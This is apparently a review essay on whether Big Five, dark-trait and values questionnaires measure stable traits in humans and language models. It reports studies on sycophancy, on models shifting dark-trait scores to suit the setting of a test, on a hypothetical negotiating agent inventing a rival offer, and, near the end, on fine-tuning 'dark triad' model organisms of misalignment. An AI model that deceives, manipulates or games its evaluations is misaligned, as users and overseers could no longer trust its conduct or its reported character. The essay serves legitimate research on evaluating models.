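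Defenders of agreeableness reasonably reply that these studies used a narrow version of it. The agreeableness scale of the Big Five Inventory covers helpfulness, trust, rudeness and quarrels, but has no items about honesty or modesty. Costa and McCrae's facets of straightforwardness and modesty cover both. O'Boyle and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Redundancy and Relative Importance of the Dark Triad*, pooled 310 samples and found that low modesty went with narcissism and low straightforwardness with psychopathy. After statistical corrections, the five-factor model accounted for 88% of the variance in psychopathy and 42% in narcissism. This is strong evidence that the Big Five framework can describe psychopathy, but weaker evidence that psychopathy is simply low agreeableness, because deliberation, a facet of conscientiousness, also helped account for it.

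### A common dark core

By 2018, psychologists had added sadism, spitefulness and others to the list of dark traits, and the traits overlapped considerably. That year Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all of them are versions of one disposition, the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. They defined D as a general tendency to maximize one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or maliciously causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. Someone high in D might think that people who get mistreated usually brought it on themselves. A sadist and a swindler would both score high, even though they want different things from their victims.

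If dark traits share a single core, known as D, it might be low agreeableness, which the Big Five already includes. Vize, Miller and Lynam (2021) argued this in *Examining the conceptual and empirical distinctiveness of Agreeableness and "dark" personality items*. They measured agreeableness with a broad set of 104 items and found that adding D did not improve predictions of self-reported aggression and crime.

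In *Testing the equivalence of the aversive core of personality and a blend*, Horsten, Thielmann and colleagues (2024) object that some of those 104 items come from the Honesty-Humility scale. The set also correlates at 0.57 with conscientiousness, much more than agreeableness normally does. On this view, Vize and colleagues had shown that D resembles a mixture of several basic traits, as Moshagen and colleagues had said from the start. When Horsten and colleagues gave the 104 items and a D questionnaire to 1,156 people in Germany, scores on the two shared only 35% of their variance.

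An earlier study by the same group used more conventional agreeableness scales and found that agreeableness and D had 40% in common. Adding D to agreeableness raised *R*² by an average of 0.13 for outcomes such as dishonest behaviour, internet trolling and seeing the world as dangerous or competitive. For empathy, adding agreeableness to D raised *R*² by 0.39. These are large differences for two supposedly identical traits. Oddly, the broader agreeableness measure overlapped less with D than the narrower one did, although it was broadened to capture more of the dark traits. The estimates evidently depend a good deal on the questionnaires and the statistical model.

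The case for low Honesty-Humility is stronger. Gordon Hodson and colleagues (2018) found that it shared up to 90% of its variance with the common factor of the Dark Triad. In their meta-analysis *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), Peter Muris and colleagues linked the Dark Triad mainly to Big Five agreeableness and Honesty-Humility, and judged it "largely" redundant.

But D covers more than the Dark Triad. In four studies with over 2,500 people, Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility*, found that D and low Honesty-Humility shared about 66% of their variance. They point out that foot length and body weight overlap about as much in men, with a correlation of 0.82, but are still different quantities. D predicted distrustful beliefs and a lack of empathy better than low Honesty-Humility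 did, though it was worse at predicting pretentiousness. D also covers people who would pay to see a disliked classmate fail an exam, which is hard to explain by greed because they lose money.

Even the 90% figure may not be conclusive for the Dark Triad. Flakus and colleagues (2025), in *The dark core and honesty-humility*, again found a nearly perfect correlation between the two traits in 677 people, but they also found some evidence that the traits relate differently to revenge. Most of the participants were young women recruited through social media, so the study needs repeating.

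Much of the dispute is about what each side counts as "agreeableness". In *Beyond low Agreeableness*, Scholz and colleagues (2022) propose a plausible way to divide antagonistic traits. Traits mainly about feeling, such as callousness, fit Big Five agreeableness best. Those mainly about behaviour, such as deceit, fit Honesty-Humility best, and those mainly about thinking, such as suspicion, fit D best. A researcher who uses a short Big Five questionnaire, as many do with language models, should expect to miss more deceit and suspicion than callousness.

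### Values overlap with some traits and hardly at all with others

The usual list of values is Shalom Schwartz's, which has ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence is concern for the people close to you, and universalism is concern for everyone and for nature. Researchers usually look at how much someone cares about each value relative to the others. A person can value something without living up to it, as when a messy person values order.

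In *Personality Traits and Personal Values* (2015), Laura Parks-Leduc and colleagues combined 60 studies to see how these values relate to the Big Five. The largest correlation was between agreeableness and benevolence, at about 0.61. Openness correlated with self-direction at about 0.52, agreeableness with power at −0.42, and conscientiousness with security at 0.37. Neuroticism had almost no relation to any of the ten. The researchers suggest that traits that involve more thinking, such as openness, relate more closely to values than mainly emotional traits do.

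These correlations still allow for many people like Tom, who is as agreeable as Maya but cares more about power. If both scores are normally distributed, a correlation of −0.42 means that about 36% of people with above-average agreeableness also place above-average importance on power. Researchers can't identify these people from their agreeableness scores alone.

These correlations show that values could improve prediction, but we need to test each outcome separately to find out whether they do. A value that is almost unrelated to the Big Five may also be unrelated to the outcome, in which case the formula gives a gain of zero.

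### Motives that people may not know they have

David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger distinguished self-attributed motives from implicit ones in *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?* (1989). A self-attributed motive is one that people say they have, as when someone agrees that they enjoy difficult challenges. An implicit motive is one that researchers infer without asking about it, so a questionnaire can miss it. They show a person ambiguous pictures, such as two people talking in an office, ask for a short story about each, and count how often certain themes come up. Stories about doing something better than before count towards achievement, stories about friendship towards affiliation, and stories about influencing others towards power.

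The two methods barely agree. When Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss combined the available studies in 2014, the average correlation was about 0.13.

McClelland and colleagues explain this by proposing that the two kinds of motive develop differently. Implicit motives come from early emotional experiences, partly before a child can talk, and respond to the pleasure of an activity itself. Self-attributed motives develop later, from what parents and others teach the child to value, and respond more to social expectations. Implicit motives should therefore predict what people tend to do over the years, while self-attributed motives should predict what they choose when asked directly. Tom might sincerely deny any interest in power and still write stories full of people impressing their bosses.

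A sceptic could reply that story scores are simply unreliable. Noise does pull correlations towards zero, by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the stories had a reliability of 0.4, which is poor, and the questionnaire had one of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.13 would mean a true one of 0.13 / √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.23. So noise can explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. The stories could still be measuring something other than motives, such as what someone has recently read. The best evidence against this is that they predict some real outcomes. For example, McClelland and Richard Boyatzis found in 1982 that a pattern of motives in stories by managers at the telephone company AT&T was associated with promotion up to 16 years later, though only for managers in non-technical jobs.

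The Big Five was never likely to pick this up, since few people describe themselves by motives they are unaware of.

### Broad factors as summaries

Defenders of the Big Five can accept most of this and keep their model. John and colleagues treat the five factors as the broad top level of a hierarchy. Broad categories are useful even when they leave out detail, just as it is useful to know that something is an animal even if you can't infer from that whether it bites. A broad factor predicts a little about many things, and someone who needs to know about one of them in particular can look at the narrower traits below it.

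Broad factors also sometimes predict behaviour better than specialised measures. DeShong, Grant and Mullins-Sweatt (2015), in *Comparing models of counterproductive workplace behaviors*, found that the Big Five predicted harmful behaviour at work better than the Dark Triad did, mostly through agreeableness and conscientiousness. A trait with a more sinister name therefore doesn't necessarily predict harmful behaviour better. However, comparing the two models doesn't show whether adding the dark traits to the Big Five would have improved the prediction.

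Measuring narrower traits does help predict behaviour. *Hierarchical Organization of Personality and Prediction of Behavior* (Paunonen, 1998) reports two studies that compared broad factors with the narrower traits that make them up. Adding the narrow traits to the factors generally improved predictions much more than adding the factors to the narrow traits, because averaging several traits into one factor had lost information that mattered for behaviour. But measuring more traits requires a longer questionnaire and creates more chances to fit noise. *R*² in a given sample never falls when a predictor is added, so a gain from 30 facets is convincing only if it also appears in new people.

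How much facets can recover depends on what they measure. Straightforwardness and modesty capture a good part of Honesty-Humility, which is why the five-factor model accounted for psychopathy so much better in O'Boyle and colleagues' meta-analysis than in Lee and Ashton's student sample. Facets capture much less of religiousness or thrift. Even the most detailed set of facets can't measure implicit motives if the scores come from people's descriptions of themselves.

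## Do Big Five questionnaires measure a trait of the model itself?

Few psychologists doubt that a Big Five questionnaire measures something lasting about the person who fills it in, though they argue about what it misses. This is far less certain for a language model with no assigned persona. A high agreeableness score might reflect the model's default character, a habit of picking high numbers, or the model's knowledge of how a good assistant ought to answer. Several teams have tried to tell these explanations apart, and most of their results cast doubt on whether the questionnaires measure a trait of the model.

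### 244 models with much the same scores

In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn and colleagues first assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity when used with language models, which is how well the items represent what the test should measure. The original items, written for people, did not have adequate content validity, but items adapted for language models could reach an adequate level. The team then gave the best of the five questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families (groups of related models, such as Llama).

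Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. A score therefore depended very little on which model answered, which makes the scores almost useless for ranking models. Four of the five traits also correlated with each other at 0.92 or higher, while in people, correlations between Big Five traits only occasionally reach 0.3. Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so the other three scores add little information once one of the four is known.

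Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning moved scores towards socially desirable traits. This may help explain the collapse. If some models have learned more thoroughly than others to describe themselves as good assistants, they will look better on every trait at once.

Models that play assigned personas show a similar problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines 37 models used in place of human survey respondents. Scales that are distinct in the human data merged into a single direction, apparently because a model reduces each persona to one overall tendency and applies it to every item. The usual check for matching factors missed some of this. On one questionnaire, 10 of the 37 models scored no better on the index of similarity between human and model factors than would be expected by chance if the items were randomly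 shuffled.

None of this shows that models lack traits. If every developer trains its models to be agreeable, all 244 could be agreeable and the questionnaire could measure each one correctly, but the scores would still be little help to someone choosing between two models.

### Six features of personality

The same team had made a more general argument in March. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence that models' Big Five answers have six features that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits.

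- **Internal**: a trait is a disposition inside the individual. Some studies find that models answer related items consistently, while others find that the answers change with the format of the test.
- **Stable over time**: some repeated tests gave similar scores, but one study found limited stability.
- **Consistent across situations**: scores shift with the wording of the prompt, the assigned persona and the conversation partner.
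- **Different between individuals**: most models show the same socially desirable profile.
- **Relevant to behaviour**: prompting for a trait changes some behaviour, but models' self-reported traits often fail to predict what they do.
- **Descriptive**: items such as "I leave my belongings around" make no sense for a chatbot, and models often refuse to answer them.

They conclude that models have none of the six features in full, so the tests do not measure an equivalent of human personality. But "in full" is a strict standard. People also get somewhat different scores when they retake a Big Five test, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that human traits predict any one behaviour rather poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The March paper describes the evidence on stability over time as inconclusive, which is a reason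 to run more tests rather than to count the feature as missing.

Much of the evidence on consistency comes from models that researchers had told to play someone else, so it also needs to be separated from evidence about a model's default character. To show that the default character is unstable, a researcher has to show that the answers shift when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the questions.

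Whether there are individual differences depends on which individuals we compare. Golden retrievers differ little from one another in friendliness, but it is still useful to know that they are friendly. They do differ from other dogs, much as instruction-tuned models differ from base models. The argument is stronger for items that don't apply to a chatbot. But bad items don't seem to be the whole problem, because the July study still found hardly any differences between models with the adapted questionnaire.

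Zierahn and colleagues leave open the possibility that models have some lasting characteristics. They suggest looking for ones that suit a language model, such as how strictly it follows instructions.

### How a habit of agreeing can look like a trait

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 ("agree") to "I worry about things" and also answers 4 to "I keep my cool". Judging by its answer about worrying, the model is rather neurotic. Judging by its answer about keeping cool, it is rather calm. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple equation to deal with such cases:

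answer = *m* + *k*·(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

- *m* is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- *k* is the keying of the item. It is +1 if agreeing indicates more of the trait, as with worrying, and −1 if agreeing indicates less of it, as with keeping cool.
- θ is the respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale from 1 to 5.
- *b* is response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says.
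- ε is random noise.

A high level of neuroticism raises the answer to "I worry about things" and lowers the answer to "I keep my cool". A response bias moves both answers the same way. Let *F* be the average answer to the forward items (*k* = +1) and *R* the average answer to the reversed ones (*k* = −1). If we ignore the noise, *F* = θ + *b* and *R* = 2*m* − θ + *b*. Solving for the trait and the bias gives:

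θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

For the model that answered 4 to both items, the estimated trait is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, the midpoint of the scale, and the bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = +1. A neuroticism scale made up only of items like "I worry about things" would give this model a 4, while one made up only of items like "I keep my cool" would give it a 2, because reverse scoring turns a 4 into a 2. A researcher could therefore make the same model look neurotic or calm by choosing the items. A person who answered 4 about worrying and 2 about keeping cool would get a trait estimate of 4 and a bias of 0, and both scales would give this person a 4, which is rather neurotic.

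The same reasoning shows what makes respondents differ from one another. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will tend to have a low *R*, and the two averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in response bias, the correlation will be positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, the correlation ρ between *F* and *R* gives the share of the differences that is due to bias:

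share due to bias = (1 + ρ)/2

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, with each item in a fresh conversation, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation (ρ) between raw scores on items worded towards the trait and items worded against it was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. Bias, the tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item says, therefore accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences in people and 81–90% in models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but ρ stayed positive for every trait without them.

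More capable models had somewhat less bias. Among the 46 models whose parameters anyone can download, larger ones had only slightly less bias, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less bias than the others. They had about as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate how quickly bias is falling.

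The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, so it does not mean that 81–90% of any one model's answers are bias. If all 56 models were equally agreeable and differed only in their tendency to choose high numbers, bias would account for 100% of the differences, however agreeable the models were. But Meyer and colleagues found that the trait estimates were mostly near the midpoint, which doesn't suggest a strong shared character. Many of their models were small, though, and other studies find more desirable profiles in larger ones.

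This also helps explain the 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found. When a scale has as many reversed items as forward ones, the bias cancels out of the score and models may look much alike. They look different on an unbalanced scale for reasons unrelated to the trait.

### Why reliability can be misleading

Response bias also makes a poor test look reliable. If all the items of a scale point the same way, a habit of choosing high numbers raises Cronbach's alpha just as a trait would. Meyer and colleagues checked this with 29 scales and tasks, the five IPIP-NEO traits plus 24 measures of risk-taking. When almost all the items pointed the same way, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good or excellent. When forward and reversed items were balanced, consistency fell to around zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 measures,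 the correlation between the share of reversed items and the consistency of answers was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that four older models generally gave valid answers to a survey about online shopping. But all 13 items were positive statements, so a response bias could have contributed to the agreement between them.

Serapio-García and colleagues used the same 300 items, which are nearly balanced, so the high alphas they reported need a different explanation. Unlike Meyer and colleagues, they had their models play assigned personas. A questionnaire can evidently detect the traits of characters that a model plays but fail to distinguish between the models' own default characters.

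Replacing the questionnaire with a choice between options does not remove response bias either. In one of the tasks, respondents choose between a safer and a riskier gamble. Someone who likes risk will choose the riskier gamble whether it is labelled A or B. A model that tends to choose the option labelled "B" will appear to seek risk when B is the riskier gamble and to avoid it when B is the safer one. Response bias was larger on the risk measures than on the personality scales. Meyer and colleagues suggest that this could be because the models' training data included more personality tests than risk tests.

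The cause of the bias is unclear. Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, whereas a general tendency to agree would push them all the same way.

### Do models recognise the test?

The 44-item Big Five Inventory has been on the internet for decades, and models have probably read it in training, along with instructions for scoring it. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how much 21 models knew about this questionnaire and three others, including one for values and one for the Dark Triad. When the most informative word was removed from an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time. Asked which dimension an item measured, the models were nearly always right, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.94 out of 1. Guessing would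 give about 0.2 for the Big Five.

They also gave the models a target score for each item and asked for an answer that would produce it. The models missed the target by 0.45 points on average, and GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

Memorisation doesn't explain all of this. Someone who had never seen a personality test could guess that "is talkative" relates to extraversion. When the researchers gave only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the average model's attempt to reproduce the item was no closer to the real wording than a general definition of the trait was. The target-score result shows only that models can produce a chosen profile on request, not that they do so without being asked.

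Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, provide better evidence that recognition affects the scores. They rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In eight models, the share of variation in answers explained by an item's Big Five trait fell from 49% to 24%. If the models had been answering from five stable traits, the rewording should have made less difference. The new items may also be somewhat worse measures of the traits, which would explain part of the drop.

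### Changing the order of the questions

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues changed things that should not affect a personality score, such as question order. They gave 25 models the Big Five Inventory and a short Dark Triad questionnaire in 250 different orders, with earlier questions and answers still visible. They used the ordinary assistant persona for the main comparison and turned off random sampling so that answers would not vary by chance. Larger models were more consistent, but even for those with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on a five-point scale across the different orders.

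If the errors on nine items are independent, averaging them reduces a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.3/√9 = 0.1, which is tolerable for a trait score. But earlier answers could well push several later ones in the same direction, and averaging reduces such shared errors less. Tosato and colleagues did not test people with the same 250 question orders, so it is hard to say how much worse the models are than people.

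Some of their other findings are harder to dismiss. Letting models reason before answering usually made their answers less consistent, although many of the models became more confident in each answer. Apparently, the models generated different justifications on different runs, which led to different answers. Rewording items to suit a language model, for instance changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before.

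This is the evidence on consistency that the March argument lacked, since the prompt assigns no new character when only the order of the questions changes. But question order can't explain the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found, because they asked each question in a fresh conversation.

### Do the scores predict what a model does?

A questionnaire with all these faults could still be useful if its scores predicted behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then had them do tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the models decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, which could bring rewards or penalties. To test sycophancy, the researchers asked about a moral dilemma, then added a user's opposing opinion and asked again to see whether the model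 would give in. They also tested for social bias and measured honesty by whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction that psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the human direction. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had almost no effect on sycophancy.

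Earlier persona experiments looked more promising because prompting for a trait changed models' social media posts and answers to ethics questions. A persona may influence how a model writes more than what it chooses in a task that doesn't mention the persona's traits.

Song and colleagues studied behaviour closer to ordinary use. They took 104 real queries, each with five possible replies, and had people rate how similar each reply was to their own thinking. The ratings showed which traits and values went with which replies. They then calculated how probable each reply was for a model, without asking the model to describe itself. A full-length and a short Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's five traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between the full questionnaire and the reply probabilities was only 0.26. People's questionnaire scores, however, helped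 predict which replies they identified with.

This is a fairer comparison than a card game, but the probability of a reply depends on its length and phrasing as well as on any trait it expresses. The gap remained after Song and colleagues adjusted for length, but they could not remove every effect of wording. A correlation across only five traits is also imprecise for any single model.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

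Kocielnik, Han and several of their colleagues suspected that the test of the Big Five in *The Personality Illusion* was too hard, so in their June 2026 paper they compared Big Five items with items based on the theory of planned behaviour. This theory predicts a specific action from a person's intention to do it, their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. For the card game, a model rates statements like "I intend to flip cards carefully" instead of rating how cautious it is in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

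They tested 11 models on four tasks, with the questionnaire and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The table gives the average correlation between behaviour and the most relevant self-report for each task.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence matching accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
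| Implicit social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average for the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07 on those tasks. So language models' self-reports can predict behaviour, and they failed to do so earlier partly because the questions asked about broad traits.

But in the same conversation, a model can see what it has just said about itself and may act to match. The sycophancy results suggest that this happened. Models described themselves similarly in both settings, but their sycophancy in one did not predict their sycophancy in the other. The honesty result is more convincing because most of it remained when self-reports and behavior were separated. The social bias result also remained, but models made more stereotyped associations when they reported a stronger intention to avoid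 bias.

Averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. For the largest Qwen model, which had done well in *The Personality Illusion*, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations, but it didn't restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

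Another reason for caution about the Big Five results in both papers is that the researchers calculated these correlations *within* each model, across changes in the system prompt and in temperature, a setting for how random the output is. A stable trait should hardly change under such conditions. If GPT-4o were equally agreeable at every temperature, its agreeableness could not correlate with anything across temperatures. The near-zero correlations are therefore weak evidence that a model has no traits, but they do show that small changes in its Big Five scores do not predict what it will do next.

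Testing whether the scores measure a lasting trait would require checking whether models that score higher also behave differently from those that score lower. This is hard to do because Zierahn and colleagues found only tiny differences between models.

### Wrong construct or wrong method?

Big Five questionnaires could fail because the Big Five are the wrong constructs for a language model, or because asking a model to rate itself is the wrong method. Replacing self-ratings with another method would help only if self-rating is the problem.

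Most of the faults described so far come from the questionnaire method, so they also affect measures of other constructs. Response bias was worse on measures of risk-taking than on the Big Five. Tosato and colleagues found unstable answers on a set of items that included the Dark Triad. The contamination study found about as much contamination for the values questionnaire as for the Big Five Inventory, and somewhat less for the Dark Triad questionnaire. When Song and colleagues compared answers to a values questionnaire with the probabilities of everyday replies, the average correlation was 0.31, only slightly higher than the 0.26 for the Big Five.

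The failure of Big Five questionnaires doesn't justify measuring dark traits or values instead, at least if those are also measured by questionnaire. A dark-trait scale with few reversed items could make some models look more sinister than others simply because they tend to choose higher numbers.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by measuring the same construct with different methods. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) lists three methods that psychologists use: self-reports, observer ratings and records of behavior. *AuAu* (2026) compares two ways of asking about authoritarianism. Answers on a fixed scale did not predict authoritarian responses in realistic situations (correlation 0.01, uncertainty range −0.47 to 0.61), whereas open-ended answers did (0.65, range 0.02 to 0.91). Both ranges are very wide, so the result only hints that the answer format matters.

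Some researchers have kept self-report but measured something other than the Big Five. Kocielnik and colleagues replaced broad traits with specific intentions, and prediction improved, at least within a conversation. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) grouped items from human questionnaires into two new dimensions, based on patterns in models' answers. Models' scores on these dimensions correlated at 0.93 with their scores eight months earlier, so self-reports can be stable. A stable self-description may still be wrong, but these results suggest that the Big Five are part of the problem too.

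*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that models have stable dispositions. The researchers had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks and recorded 23 aspects of how they worked, such as whether they asked the user questions and whether they stated their assumptions. A model's profile from one set of tasks was still recognisable in a completely different set. But the models were poor at reporting these tendencies. When asked how they usually behave, they gave answers that matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 aspects.

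Instead of relying on self-reports, the same team also had other language models read records of the tasks and describe them in terms of either the 23 aspects or Schwartz's ten values. A simple classifier could tell which of two models had done a task 92.2% of the time from the descriptions of working habits and 72.8% of the time from the descriptions of values, where guessing would give 50%. The judges also agreed with one another much less about the values. So a human construct can pick up real differences between models when another model does the rating, though less well than one designed around the models' work. Song and colleagues did not include the Big Five in this comparison, and an observer's rating of a model's agreeableness may still be more informative than the model's own.

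## What do dark traits add?

Manipulation, entitlement and callousness are close to the failures that people fear from AI, and a Big Five profile could look reassuring whether or not a model has these traits. For example, an AI agent that negotiates with suppliers for a small company might be courteous, well organised, curious and calm, yet invent a rival offer to get a lower price. The Big Five Inventory has no items on honesty, so the agent could start or stop lying without changing any of its answers. Dark Triad questionnaires include items on flattery, lying and using people, so in principle they should detect the change.

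Response bias can distort scores on dark-trait questionnaires, as it can on any questionnaire, so some researchers have measured dark traits through the choices models make in concrete situations. Others have trained models to describe themselves as dark personalities, to see what else changes.

### Everyday situations instead of self-descriptions

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a test called TRAIT, with 1,000 items for each of the Big Five and Dark Triad traits. They used GPT-4 to expand the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad into 1,600 more specific descriptions, and to write five everyday situations for each description. Every situation ends with a question and four possible answers, two that fit a high level of the trait and two that fit a low level. In one extraversion item, a user walks to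 clear their head, finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. The model can recommend walking alone or bringing another friend. Two psychology professionals judged a sample of 200 items and told high answers from low ones 97.5% of the time.

The new format reduces some practical problems. When eight models could answer in their own words, they refused 45.7% of the Short Dark Triad items on average, but only 3.3% of TRAIT's dark items. Reordering the options changed 66.5% of the answers to the questionnaire and 28.2% of the answers to TRAIT, which is still a lot. The format also changes what the test measures. The items are requests from users, so a high score for Machiavellianism means the model recommends manipulating people. A model could give such advice and still be honest with its own users, or the reverse.

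GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet scored 86 and 87 out of 100 for agreeableness and between 0 and 11 on the dark traits. The five models with post-training averaged 9.3 on the dark traits, compared with 27.0 for the four base models. Most of this gap seems to come from training on example responses. When developers used this training to turn Llama 2 7B into the assistant Tulu 2, agreeableness rose by 22.9 points and psychopathy fell by 49.8. Later training on preferences between answers made almost no difference.

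These results show that post-training suppresses dark answers, but not that the dark scores add information. Agreeableness rose as the dark traits fell, so either measure would have shown that the training made the model nicer. Scores near zero also make it hard to rank the best models. They can make a trait look more consistent than it is, because a model that rejects every narcissistic option will always give the same kind of answer. This could explain why models gave the same kind of answer in all five versions of a situation 61.2% of the time for narcissism, compared with 11.7% for agreeableness.

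### Scores that change with the setting

A test of character is less useful if the score depends on why the test is taking place. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave TRAIT's dark items to seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The baseline prompt told each model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Machiavellianism had the highest median score, narcissism was lower, and psychopathy was close to zero for most models. The researchers then repeated the items in four other settings:

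- **A job at a psychological treatment centre**, where kind answers should help.
- **A court review of readiness for release**, where stable and reliable answers should help.
- **A senior job restructuring a company**, with decisions that hurt employees, where ruthless answers might help.
- **A forensic evaluation after a serious incident**, where signs of impairment might lead to treatment instead of prison.

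The prompts described the setting and what was at stake, but didn't tell the model how to answer. Most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores fell when they were applying to the treatment centre and rose when they were applying for the restructuring job. The legal settings had smaller and less consistent effects. Psychopathy scores changed less predictably, partly because they could hardly fall in models that started near zero.

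Popa and colleagues measured both the size of a change and how consistent it was. Let *u* be the number of items on which a model switched from a low-trait answer to a high-trait one, *d* the number on which it switched the other way, and *n* the total number of items. The two measures are:

change in score = (*u* − *d*)/*n*

consistency of direction = (*u* − *d*)/(*u* + *d* + 1)

The second formula is equivalent to the study's but simpler. Suppose a model switches up on 40 of 1,000 items and down on 10. Its score rises by 3 points, and its consistency is 30/51, or about 0.59. If another model switches up on 340 items and down on 310, its score also rises by 3 points, but its consistency is only 30/651, or about 0.05. The setting pushed the first model in one direction, while the second mostly changed its answers at random. In the study, the shifts in Machiavellianism and narcissism were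 the most consistent.

In a further experiment, the prompts openly asked the models to make a bad impression, such as a "ruthless strategic profile" for the restructuring job. Most models' scores on Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. In some of these conditions, GPT-4.1 gave no valid answer to 37% to 61% of the items, presumably because of safety mechanisms, but its remaining answers shifted as strongly as any other model's.

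People also fake personality tests, but psychologists usually assume that someone who exaggerates a trait in a job interview has a real level of it, which a more relaxed test could reveal. It is less clear that a model has a real level. A prompt promising privacy is just another context, and we have no particular reason to think that a model answers more truthfully in it. Each introduction to the test may give the model a brief persona, so that it answers as a typical applicant for that job would. The shifts in its answers would then reflect its knowledge of job applicants and be weak evidence about its default character.

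People with dark traits are also more likely to misreport them. A manipulative applicant to the treatment centre would give the same answers as a kind one. A low score on dark traits in a setting that rewards kindness is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

The scores could still be useful for comparing models if the models kept the same ranking in every setting. Popa and colleagues focus on each model's change from its own baseline, which doesn't show whether the ranking holds. That change may also be worth measuring. For example, a company would want to know if a model's advice becomes more manipulative whenever the user's job involves layoffs. But this would describe how the model responds to one kind of situation, so the company would need to test the model in the situations it cares about.

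### What happens when researchers train a model on dark answers

If a dark trait is more than a style of answering questionnaires, inducing it should change other behaviour. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* by creating models with dark traits. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study a disease by producing it in mice.

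The study began with 318 people, who filled in the Short Dark Triad and an empathy questionnaire, judged moral dilemmas, and played games involving risk and deception. The empathy questionnaire separately measures understanding what others feel (cognitive empathy), sharing those feelings (affective empathy), and responding with the opposite feeling, such as enjoyment of their pain (affective dissonance). People with darker traits tended to report less affective empathy and more affective dissonance.

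The other measures predicted some dark traits much better than others. In people left out of the analysis, these measures explained about 54% of the variance in psychopathy and 26% in Machiavellianism. The figure for narcissism was −9%, which means the predictions were worse than assuming everyone had the average score. The psychopathy predictions relied mainly on the affective empathy scales, and to a lesser extent on age and gender. None of the games or dilemmas contributed, so the psychopathy result mostly links one questionnaire to another.

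Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families on dark answers to existing questionnaires. They trained separate versions for each dark trait, on as few as 36 questionnaire items, and a combined version on about 140. They tested the fine-tuned models on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training data, and on the empathy questionnaire, the dilemmas and a deception game.

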